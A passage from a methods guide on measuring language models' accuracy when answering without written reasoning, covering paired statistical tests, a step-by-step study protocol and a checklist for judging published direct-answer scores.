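Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ at the usual 5% threshold:

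$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two results on a question. For right-or-wrong scoring, this equals the share of questions whose result changes, minus $\delta^2$. If 16% of results change, as in the example, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 questions. Treating the conditions as separate samples would call for about 1,550 in each. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than the unpaired formula.

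Dropping violations reduces this advantage, because a question that the model answered directly under only one of the two prompts no longer has a pair. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice prompts, keeps every question by treating unscored ones as incorrect. It then counts how many questions each method "broke" and "fixed" relative to direct answering. An evaluator of a no-reasoning condition can likewise keep violations and score them as incorrect.

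Strict scores can still mislead if the prompts produce different violation rates. If filler makes the model comply more often, its strict score will rise even if its latent computation is no better. Running the paired test on both the strict and the ordinary scores will reveal this, because the ordinary score should then stay level or fall.

If the model answers each question several times, those replies aren't independent, so the evaluator should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole questions instead of single replies. A study that makes many comparisons also needs a stricter significance threshold. *A, B, C, or Stable?* applies Holm's correction to 36 comparisons per benchmark, testing the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by 36, the next against 0.05 divided by 35, and so on until one fails.

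### A protocol for a small study

This protocol suits one or two people testing a few models on about 300 questions. With that many questions and a score near 45%, the margin of error is about 5.6 points.

1. **Choose the definition.** Answer only is the best default. Before trying any prompts, write down what counts as a violation, what counts as unreadable, which answer counts and how violations affect the main score.
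2. **Choose the questions.** Collect about 350 open questions with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Set aside 50 for trying out prompts, and work out the score from always giving the most common answer.
3. **Prepare the comparison sets.** Make a copy of each test question with altered numbers, to detect recalled answers. Generate control problems of increasing length.
4. **Record the model.** Note the exact model name and version, the provider, the date and the thinking setting. Use the developer's own service where possible, and confirm on a few hard questions that the reported reasoning tokens are zero.
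5. **Write the prompt.** Put every instruction before the question and only a short cue after it. Try several wordings on the 50 spare questions and pick the one with the fewest violations, without looking at accuracy.
6. **Add enforcement.** On an open model, supply an empty thinking block and a prefilled answer box, and allow only digits. On a closed model, use a schema with a single integer field if the service offers one. Run the spare questions with and without enforcement to check that it doesn't change answers that were already bare.
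7. **Run the test.** Mix the test, altered and control questions in random order at temperature zero, if the service allows it. Save each complete response, including reasoning fields, token counts, the reason the reply ended and the response time. Run the same questions with thinking on and a generous token limit, as an upper reference.
8. **Label every reply twice.** One label records whether the answer was correct, wrong, unreadable or missing, and the other whether the reply broke the condition. A program can do most of this, and for a few hundred short replies a person should read them all with the model's name and the correctness label hidden. Any judge model needs a rule for replies that it fails to label. GPT-5.5's content filter blocked 30 of Lei and colleagues' 22,748 prefilled replies.
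9. **Calculate the scores.** Report the strict score, the ordinary score, the answer-only rate and the share of unreadable replies for each model and benchmark, with 95% margins. Use the exact paired test to compare prompts or models.
10. **Check for other explanations.** Compare the original questions with their altered copies, again as pairs. Look at whether control scores collapse as problems get longer, and whether token counts or response times grow. If a closed model passes the long controls and gives no usable token counts, label its score unverified.
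11. **Release the material.** Publish the prompts, the settings, the scoring program and every raw reply with its two labels. If publishing the altered questions would spoil them for later use, release the program that made them.

The raw replies matter most. With them, a reader who prefers another definition or another treatment of violations can recalculate the score in minutes.

### Judging someone else's score

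Readers of a published direct-answer score can look for the same information, which the table lists along with what to assume if any of it is missing.

| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and thinking setting, with dates | The setting may since have changed, or may never have turned thinking off. |
| The exact prompt, including examples, prefill and any text after the question | The prompt may have asked for steps, or added text that works as filler. |
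| The answer-only rate for each model on each benchmark | On open-ended maths, the score may come mostly from written working. An average over models can hide this. |
| Reasoning-token counts | A closed model may have reasoned out of sight. |
| The treatment of violations and unreadable replies | The score could be a lower limit, an upper limit, or a score on an easier set of questions. |
| Control problems that need written steps | A high score could come from hidden reasoning or from latent computation. |
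| A test for recalled answers | On a published benchmark, some of the score may be memory. |

By these criteria, the 54.9% that Lan and colleagues report for GPT-5.1 on GSM8K is much better evidence of direct answering than the 79% or more from Su and colleagues' "Nothing" condition, for which they report no prompt, compliance count or token counts.

A chart of no-reasoning scores across several models should also show each model's answer-only rate, because changes in compliance can distort the trend. If each generation complied more often and violations counted as wrong, scores would rise even if latent computation did not improve. If violations were scored as usual, better compliance would hide real growth. Redwood Research reports that its estimate of how fast no-reasoning ability grows is roughly robust to adding longer and multi-turn questions, keeping only questions with measured human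 times, dropping any single model, and splitting the questions by subject. These checks change the questions and the models, so they can't show whether newer models break the no-reasoning condition more or less often than older ones.
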